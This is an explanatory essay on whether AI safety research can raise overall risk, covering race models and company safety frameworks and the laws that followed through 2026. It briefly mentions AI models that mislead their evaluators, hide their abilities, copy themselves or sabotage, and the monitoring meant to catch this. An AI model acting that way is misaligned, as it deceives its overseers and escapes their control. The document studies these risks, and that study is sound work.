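Scores on around half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capability, so a company can improve them just by training a larger model. That larger model is also likely to know more about making weapons. The researchers criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such benchmark score as a safety measure. The score came from part of a bias test that the test's creators had included only to check reading comprehension.

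OpenAI had judged InstructGPT by two kinds of measure from the top of the table, human preference and TruthfulQA. But it compared models built from the same GPT-3, so greater size can't explain the improvement. A correlation across different models suggests which problems will shrink as models grow, but it doesn't show whether a particular technique works. Companies that build more capable models may also do more safety training, which would raise the correlations. That can't fully explain them, because TruthfulQA scores also rose with capability among models that hadn't yet been trained for chat (a correlation of 69.7 per cent).

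The claim that safety research is capability research therefore fits some parts of the field much better than others. Teaching a model to refuse help with weapons is much easier to separate from making it more capable than making its answers more accurate or more popular is, because larger models do worse at refusing such help unless someone intervenes. The correlations come from models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, which 2026 models have far surpassed, so the exact figures need recalculating before anyone applies them to current systems.

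### Problems that leaders can see

Research can hasten the release of a model without making it more capable. A company that can't stop its model from explaining how to make a virus may not dare to sell it, and solving that problem removes a reason to wait. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) builds a general argument on this point.

Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, and assumes they are unlikely to allow a model's release until the problem is solved. His examples include a model that helps terrorists or says it wants humans to go extinct. "Illegible" problems are obscure, hard to understand or overlooked by most people, so leaders may release a model without solving them. One reader suggested gradual disempowerment as an example, in which most people lose power as AI spreads, even if the systems do what their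 owners want.

Suppose a company will not release a model until it solves a visible problem, which will take three years. Solving a hidden problem will take five. The company releases the model in year three, with two years of work left on the hidden problem. If extra researchers help solve the visible problem in two years, the company releases the model a year earlier, with three years of work left on the hidden problem. If they instead persuade the company that the hidden problem is real, the company waits until year five. Dai therefore thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, while work on visible problems may do more harm than good.

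*When is AI safety research harmful* gives a similar argument but notes that it is weaker if safety failures vary in size, because then every bit of safety research helps. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne have formalized a related worry, that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails.

The strongest objection to Dai's argument is that leaders may not wait. If the company in the example would release its model in year two regardless, the extra researchers make the model safer without bringing its release forward. One commenter recalled that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI also launched ChatGPT while admitting that it would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

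Dai answered that his argument could apply only to problems that would delay a release. That restriction fixes the argument's logic, but the argument then covers much less safety work. It may still cover RLHF, if Habryka is right that companies could not have sold chatbots without it, but it would not cover most research on dangers that companies already tolerate.

Visible problems can also be dangerous. Dai thought of the argument after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that without Carlsmith's help, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also argued that the best time to work on a danger may be once it is visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it.

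John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's conclusion but not with his reasoning. He distrusts arguments that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. He argues instead that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and RLHF is his main example. Christiano had considered a version of this worry, that a model trained to look good may hide its faults. He replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it.

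Making hidden problems visible largely avoids Dai's objection, since it gives leaders a new reason to wait. People can also do this inside a company. When a reader suggested that someone could join Anthropic to explain neglected problems to its staff, Dai agreed and hoped Carlsmith would do so. Even work on a visible problem can support caution if it fails publicly. Another reader gave the example of research in which attackers keep defeating the safeguards on AI models, which gives regulators a reason to be stricter. But explaining a danger to leaders still achieves little if they won't wait once they understand it, unless voters or legislators are listening too.

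### If safety costs too much

Dai worries about safety work that companies want. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* raises the opposite worry, about safety work that slows them down. It rests on four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
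3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong campaigning and regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safeguards that researchers recommend.

If all four are true, cautious companies fall behind and investors move their money to the reckless ones. The reckless companies' better models then help them build the next generation faster. In that case, doing good safety research under weak regulation could be worse than doing less of it.

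The author calls the second premise "perhaps the weakest". Testing takes computing power, and a failed test can mean retraining a model. A cautious company may also turn down profitable contracts. The post mentions Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, after which the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, stopping federal contractors from using its products. But investors may prefer a company that is less likely to cause a public disaster, and business customers may pay for a model that is less likely to leak their data. The author doubts that investors care much, since few fund safety research or press for regulation. But the author also concedes that the leading companies' models are about equally capable despite their different attitudes to safety.

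RLHF is also evidence against the second premise, at least for some kinds of safety work. It added less than 2 per cent to the computing bill and made the product better, so even a reckless company had a commercial reason to use it. Such a company has no similar reason to run a safety test that might delay a launch by months. Without regulation, companies will tend to adopt the safety work that helps them sell and neglect the work that only reduces danger. Opponents of AI can therefore reasonably object to the first kind and still want a law that requires the second.

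## Can better safety raise total AI risk? Two formal arguments

Even safety work that earns a company nothing could make an AI disaster worse if it only delays the disaster until the technology is more powerful. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) use this possibility to argue against some safety measures. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a different danger, that competing companies will respond to better safety research by racing faster.

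### The climber and the chalk

Suppose a rock climber is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Anyone who cares about her should refuse, because the chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, and the higher fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

Cappelen and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI. Their main version has four premises:

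1. AI will fail at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. You expect the first failure to leave the world worse off if AI is more powerful by then.
3. You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide a safety measure than if you don't.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things worse.

The third premise implies that the safety measure makes the first failure happen at greater power. The second implies that such a failure is worse, and the fourth that you shouldn't provide the measure. The argument only requires failures at greater power to be worse on average, just as higher falls do more damage on average even though a climber might land on a pillow or on a spike. It also doesn't apply to most ordinary safety measures, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make the scalpel more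 dangerous next year.

Nobody in this argument has to feel reassured or take more risks. The extra harm comes entirely from the delay.

### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. Safety depends on fallible regulators, programmers and off switches, which limits how reliable it can become ("bottlenecking"). Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last because it requires more precision, while doing damage requires none (the "perfection barrier"). If people use AI itself to improve safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may grow together, but the balance between them will fluctuate, and one brief shift towards harm could be enough to cause a catastrophe ("equilibrium fluctuation").

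Mitigators reject the second premise and propose the equivalent of a safety net. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary precautions such as antiviral drugs, but they think undoing a disaster is much harder than causing one, just as ripples in a pond are harder to smooth out than to make. They add that mitigation may delay failures or spread them over a wider range of dates. If damage grows steeply with power, the extra damage from later failures will outweigh the damage saved by earlier ones. They concede that providing handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because handles would help the climber break her fall as well as get higher.

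Holists look beyond the first failure, and some hope that a worse one would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues reply that, in the climbing analogy, if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. They admit they can't refute someone who thinks a bad enough fall would end climbing for good. Other holists think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this view a dangerous gamble.

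The remaining holists think a catastrophe is coming anyway, so people should at least prevent the smaller disasters before it. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. You should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but doubt that anyone can be so sure that an AI catastrophe is coming. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more money, which could bring the catastrophe forward. This second reply, unlike their main argument, depends on people being reassured.

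### When failure is not certain

A small example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI passes through three stages of power, and a failure does 1 unit of damage at the first stage, 10 at the second and 100 at the third. Any failure ends development. Safety work lowers the chance of failure at each stage, except that in the middle column an AI that gets through the first two stages is bound to fail at the third. In the right-hand column, the chance of failure at the third stage is the same as at the earlier stages, and an AI that gets through all three stays safe.

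| Chance of failure at each stage | Expected damage if AI is bound to fail in the end | Expected damage if AI can get through the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.0 | 15.5 |
| 30% | 51.4 | 17.1 |
| 20% | 65.8 | 14.6 |
| 10% | 82.0 | 9.1 |

At 50 per cent, for example, the middle figure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 100 = 28. When eventual failure is certain, every improvement in safety makes things worse, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. When it isn't, cutting the chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent makes things slightly worse, because AI reaches the most dangerous stage more often. Cutting it to 20 per cent or below makes things better, so small improvements are the easiest to cancel out, as with hen cages and cigarettes.

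The example also assumes that a failure ends development. A climber who falls stops climbing, but companies may continue developing AI after an accident. If they do, and only the last failure is unavoidable, safety work that cuts the chance of each earlier failure from 50 to 20 per cent lowers expected damage from 105.5 to 102.2. The argument depends on early failures stopping AI, or at least slowing it. People who favour accident leveraging hope to make that happen.

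Whether failure is unavoidable depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant yearly risk eventually makes failure almost certain. But if the yearly risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the total risk is only about 19 per cent, no matter how many years pass. The perfection barrier is a reason to doubt that the risk could keep halving, but it doesn't prove that this is impossible.

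A reader of the LessWrong post about Cappelen and colleagues' paper objected that the main safety measure people argue for is a pause in AI development. A pause is more like talking the climber down than giving her chalk. The third premise doesn't apply to it, because AI doesn't become more powerful during a pause. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view. So even if their argument is sound, it counts only against safety measures that let development continue.

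### Why rivals skimp on safety

The rock climber has no competitors, but in a race model each company's choice of speed depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

An early example comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report that a journal published in 2016. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams settles on

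safety = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

where *e* is how much a team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the teams mind losing only half as much, two teams take full precautions, while five teams run a 60 per cent risk. If the two teams in the first case know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

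Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that adding companies moves resources from safety to speed. Once there are enough companies, they race to build general AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

Unlike those two results, a 2022 model by Robert Trager and colleagues shows what happens when researchers discover a better way to make AI safe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. A breakthrough makes an AI system of any given performance safer, but it also lets companies deploy a more powerful and riskier system to beat their rivals. Competition can cancel the whole safety gain. Total risk rises only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

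In the same model, safety research always helps if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they can't respond by pushing it further. It therefore helps most reliably when companies ignore the danger.

The type of safety gain may matter too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies and a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If either company's AI gets ahead of the threshold, both risk a disaster. The companies race if that risk is low and hold back if it is high. A measure that makes getting ahead of the threshold less dangerous could therefore start a race, whereas one that makes the threshold rise faster makes holding back more likely.

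Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to hold back, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. The results may differ because companies in the newer model choose repeatedly, so each can respond when it sees the other speed up, while teams in the older model choose only once.

### How Gan's model works

Gan's model follows three companies from the point when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each company uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research on more capable AI, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers, and the period lasts 18 months.

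Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the amount spent on research only doubles the speed of progress. More capable AI also speeds up research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. The risk of catastrophe in each month is

risk = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having AI at its current level, *k* is the danger of each further step up, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later risk by 0.36. Companies that slow down therefore know more about safety when they reach each level, but they also spend longer there, which adds risk.

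The monthly risks add up to *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is about 1.39, so the chance is 75 per cent. Three-quarters of *H* comes from the last three months.

A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each company takes into account only a third of the risk that its own speed adds. Each also wants to arrive first, because a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises its chance of winning the main commercial prize from 33 per cent to 55 per cent. So a racing company will accept a month's delay only if it cuts *H* by at least 0.083. If all three had to move together, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

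### How much of the safety gain the race takes back

Suppose safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. If the companies kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But a delay now has less danger to remove, so the companies gain less by waiting. They raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Their faster pace cancels about 3 of the 12 percentage points by which the risk would have fallen.

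| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old pace | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | – |
| 25% higher | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| 100% higher | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% | 29% |

This is a rebound, far short of a backfire. Companies in the bottom row already use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety and the rest for research, so they cannot speed up further. If they could, they might lose more of the gain.

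Better safety research can also slow the race. When its productivity is a quarter below the baseline, companies put 95 per cent of their computing power into research and accept an 89 per cent risk, because delay does too little good to be worthwhile. When productivity rises to the baseline, they cut that share to 50 per cent. The risk then falls by 14 points, compared with 11 if they had used 50 per cent all along. Gan's range of 26 to 34 per cent therefore applies only to improvements above the baseline.

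### A common limit on speed

If the three companies had to choose one research share for all of them, a share of 0.06 per cent of computing power would maximise their joint profits. The period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would be 6 per cent, far below any level that safety research achieves in the table. But a share that small is close to a ban on research.

A milder limit reduces the risk much less. If the companies may delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, their best common share is 7.7 per cent and the risk is 47 per cent. Doubling the productivity of safety research, without any limit, lowers the risk to 44 per cent. So in this model, a one-year delay reduces the risk about as much as a very large advance in safety research, and only a drastic limit reduces it far more.

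The two policies also work well together. A rule that held the companies at 50 per cent would not reduce the risk by itself, but it would stop them from going faster in response to a safety improvement. The 25 per cent improvement would then cut the risk to 63 per cent instead of 66.

If only one company slows to 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every company. Audits that do not limit speed, like those in the White House Accord of September 2026, would not slow the race in this model.

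Gan also found that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the figures illustrative. The 75 per cent risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also took the effect of a safety regime from that example and used it to set the productivity of safety research. The 50 per cent research share is also an assumption. Gan adjusted how much a head start matters until racing companies chose that share, so the model can't predict how fast companies would race. It can only show how they might respond to changes once they are racing at that speed.

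The fit fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because no value for the head-start advantage then makes 50 per cent a stable choice. Companies can still race when the fit fails. With the head-start advantage at its usual value, a shorter period makes them race at the 95 per cent ceiling. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the risk, though the risk at full speed should be higher than an overall estimate.

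When the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, a common limit still cuts it to about 4 per cent. Gan did not calculate the rebound for that case, so the range of 26 to 34 per cent may not apply.

Two other assumptions affect the rebound directly. The first is that companies lose nothing by taking computing power away from customers. Real companies need the revenue, so the model may exaggerate how far they would speed up. The second is that companies know the true risk and care about it. Better safety research would not reassure a company that thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible, and such a company may already be going as fast as it can.

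### A race between volunteers

Real people may not behave like the companies in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 340 volunteers from Prolific, who played online in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. The safe choice moved the player forward 1 step. The unsafe choice moved the player forward 1.5 steps and brought a higher immediate payment. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

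The player in front at the end won a prize, but could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of losing it was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. For a player who chose it in every round, the chance was 60 per cent in one group and 90 per cent in another.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people facing a 90 per cent maximum would play more safely than people facing 60 per cent. They did not, so this comparison gives no sign of risk compensation. Players' general taste for risk did not predict their choices. A group added later faced a maximum of only 10 per cent. The statistical analysis suggests that these players chose the unsafe option more often, as expected under risk compensation, but one passage in the paper reports the opposite.

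The finding in the title is weak. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of an unsafe choice. This only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048), and in another version of the analysis it did not (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, the estimated association was reversed. The finding also came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned predictions had failed.

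The evidence that players copied each other was much stronger. An unsafe choice by the opponent roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round.

An experiment with volunteers can show that people will match a rival's risky choice even when they have no special taste for risk, but it can't show how often companies do so. Companies have lawyers, investors and safety staff, and they make decisions over months with billions of dollars at stake. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the race. And since every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

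Theory also doesn't settle whether falling behind makes people reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled rival countries and found that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Companies' records would be better evidence than a game-theoretic model. Researchers could check whether companies spend less time testing an AI model when a competitor has just released a better one, and whether they release more powerful models sooner once a safety method has improved.

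## AI companies' safety policies and the laws that followed

Since 2023, AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. Successive versions show what each company did when its rivals kept developing AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made parts of these frameworks compulsory.

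### A promise to stop

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It was meant to prevent catastrophes that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

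Each level required two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures protected a model before release, when a thief could already copy its weights, the numbers that make it work. Deployment measures covered the release itself. At ASL-3, security had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the weights, and experts had to try hard to misuse the model before customers got it. Anthropic promised to pause if it became able to build a more capable model before it had the matching safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

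In the first version of its policy, Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' models from that baseline to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company excused its own risks by pointing to a rival's.

### Conditional pause or licence to continue?

Within weeks, people who worked on AI risk were arguing about whether such policies would help. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called them "pauses done right" in an October 2023 post. He argued that a demand to pause has to include the conditions for resuming, and that these policies did. Companies could agree to the conditions first, and governments could enforce them later.

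Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied that responsible scaling policies were "risk management done wrong". Established industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then estimate whether they are below that level. Anthropic had done neither, so it could keep building while nobody knew how large the risk was. He also thought that the word "responsible" would reassure governments that they did not need to act.

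Paul Christiano, whose organisation had helped develop the idea, took a position between them. He thought that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but that good company policies would help in the meantime and make regulation more likely.

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that the goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe, which supports part of Campos's reading. Whether the policy was also a conditional pause depended on what the company would do when a condition was met.

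### Three years of revisions

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy. The table lists the main ones, along with those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published their first frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024, respectively.

| Date | Company | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Better tracking of whether it follows the policy | Tests every six months instead of three; safeguards may drop if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
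| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Security levels for each dangerous ability; a plan for models that deceive their developers | Its adoption of the measures may depend on other companies |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | New thresholds for help to state weapons programmes and for automated AI research | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Categories for models that copy themselves or hide their abilities | Tests of persuasion; a critical-risk model may be released if a rival has released a similar one |
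| May 2025 | Anthropic | – | Sophisticated insiders no longer count among the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | A threshold for harmful manipulation; more review of models used inside the company | – |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular reports on overall risk; a public list of safety goals | The promise to pause; the commitment to security against theft by states |
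| April 2026 | Anthropic | The trust that helps oversee the company may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory monitoring of its most capable training runs | – |

Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies added clauses that let them do less if their rivals did less. Anthropic's first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. The race models predict such clauses, since a company that slows down alone bears the whole disadvantage of slowing.

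OpenAI's change in 2025 was smaller than it sounded. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high" ones with suitable safeguards. But the old scores already took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model could already have qualified as medium if OpenAI had contained the danger. The exception for rivals and the removal of persuasion tests did loosen the policy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's recent models had already reached the medium level for persuasion. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to risks from models used inside the company, but complained that the framework did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

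### Anthropic drops the pause

The largest single change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language and divided the old commitments into steps Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and steps it recommended for the whole industry.

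The reasons Anthropic (2026) gave were that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had become less interested in safety rules, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

The ambiguity is a problem for Hubinger's argument, which relied on clear conditions. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended.

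A promise to pause also gives a company a reason not to notice that it has reached the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports this as one of Anthropic's arguments for the change. One threshold was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

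Some outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes people who now consider such commitments worthless and expect companies to do nothing that would seriously interfere with their business. Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, were less critical. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic still writes the reports itself, and it must have them reviewed externally only in narrow circumstances.

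They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra openness. They also pointed out that if no company can realistically slow down alone, Anthropic has a strong reason to campaign for rules that bind everyone, and they thought it was doing too little of this.

### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI came closer to a conditional pause in August 2026. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt development if a model had "critical" abilities, until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some of the work.

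*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing bill, whereas the RLHF that made InstructGPT easier to sell added less than 2 per cent, so companies have a commercial reason to avoid this safeguard.

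On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated critical. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported its release three days later.

A threshold did stop some work for about a month, and OpenAI added expensive safeguards before the release. Hubinger could fairly count that as a success. But OpenAI had written the threshold, judged when Astra reached it and decided when the safeguards were good enough, while also rewriting the framework. The Financial Times had also reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

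### What the laws took from the companies

By early 2026, Anthropic and eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks. Anthropic says that these policies helped to inform the new laws. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund go further and call the frameworks a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, and the clauses of the laws support this.

| Company practice | What the law now requires |
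|---|---|
| Publishing a framework with thresholds and safeguards | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require one from large developers; the EU's code of practice requires companies to give theirs to regulators |
| Publishing test results with a new model | SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a frontier model |
| Assessing models used only inside the company | SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risk for the state's emergency office |
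| Letting staff report breaches of the policy | SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers |
| Inviting outsiders to test models | Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028; the EU code requires outside evaluation in many cases |
| Promising to pause | No equivalent in SB 53 or the RAISE Act; a weaker version in the EU code |

The laws also require companies to tell the government quickly when something goes wrong, a duty the frameworks had mostly lacked. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours under a law that takes effect in January 2027. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

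SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's promises partly enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it has published and may not make false statements about its risks. But it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause less than two months after the law took effect. It had already published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate compliance document in May, and said that its main framework included practices beyond what the law required. A company with two documents can weaken the voluntary one without necessarily breaking the law.

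Law has also led OpenAI to return to a risk it had dropped. The company stopped testing specifically for persuasion in 2025, but the EU code requires companies to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to match the Californian and European rules, has a section on harmful manipulation.

The penalties are small. The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act is $1 million. The Act covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any of them. In Europe the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the European Commission has been able to impose these fines and restrict a model's access to the market since 2 August 2026.

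### Is this a ratchet?

California and New York both enacted milder AI laws than their legislatures had first passed. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed before the RAISE Act became law.

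Required audits returned in Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require them every year. Illinois had no earlier law of this kind to build on, just as Massachusetts had no earlier law on cages when it passed one stricter than California's. In both cases, a mild law in one state may have made it easier to pass a stricter one in another. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents is weaker evidence of this effect, because its legislature chose 72 hours before California's SB 53 became law.

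Company policies may not have been necessary for the laws either. The EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose AI when Anthropic published its framework, and some of the wording in SB 53, a state law, came from the federal government. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked this first federal reporting duty in January 2025, but SB 53 uses the same threshold.

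### Overrides, delays and the White House Accord

Congress has tried to stop states from regulating AI, much as it tried to override their rules on pork. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump told the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a single national policy. The White House (2026) published its proposed framework, but it was still not law in July 2026. SB 53 also stops Californian cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a mild law can block stricter local ones.

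The EU has postponed some duties under its AI Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring staff or deciding who gets credit. The delay did not change the rules for general-purpose models. Because the postponed duties remain in the law, the change is more like the delay to Europe's ban on cages than a repeal.

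The clearest case of a voluntary measure taking the place of law is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
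2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. As Gan notes, it also does not require companies to publish the audit results. In Gan's model, the Accord would not slow the race. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

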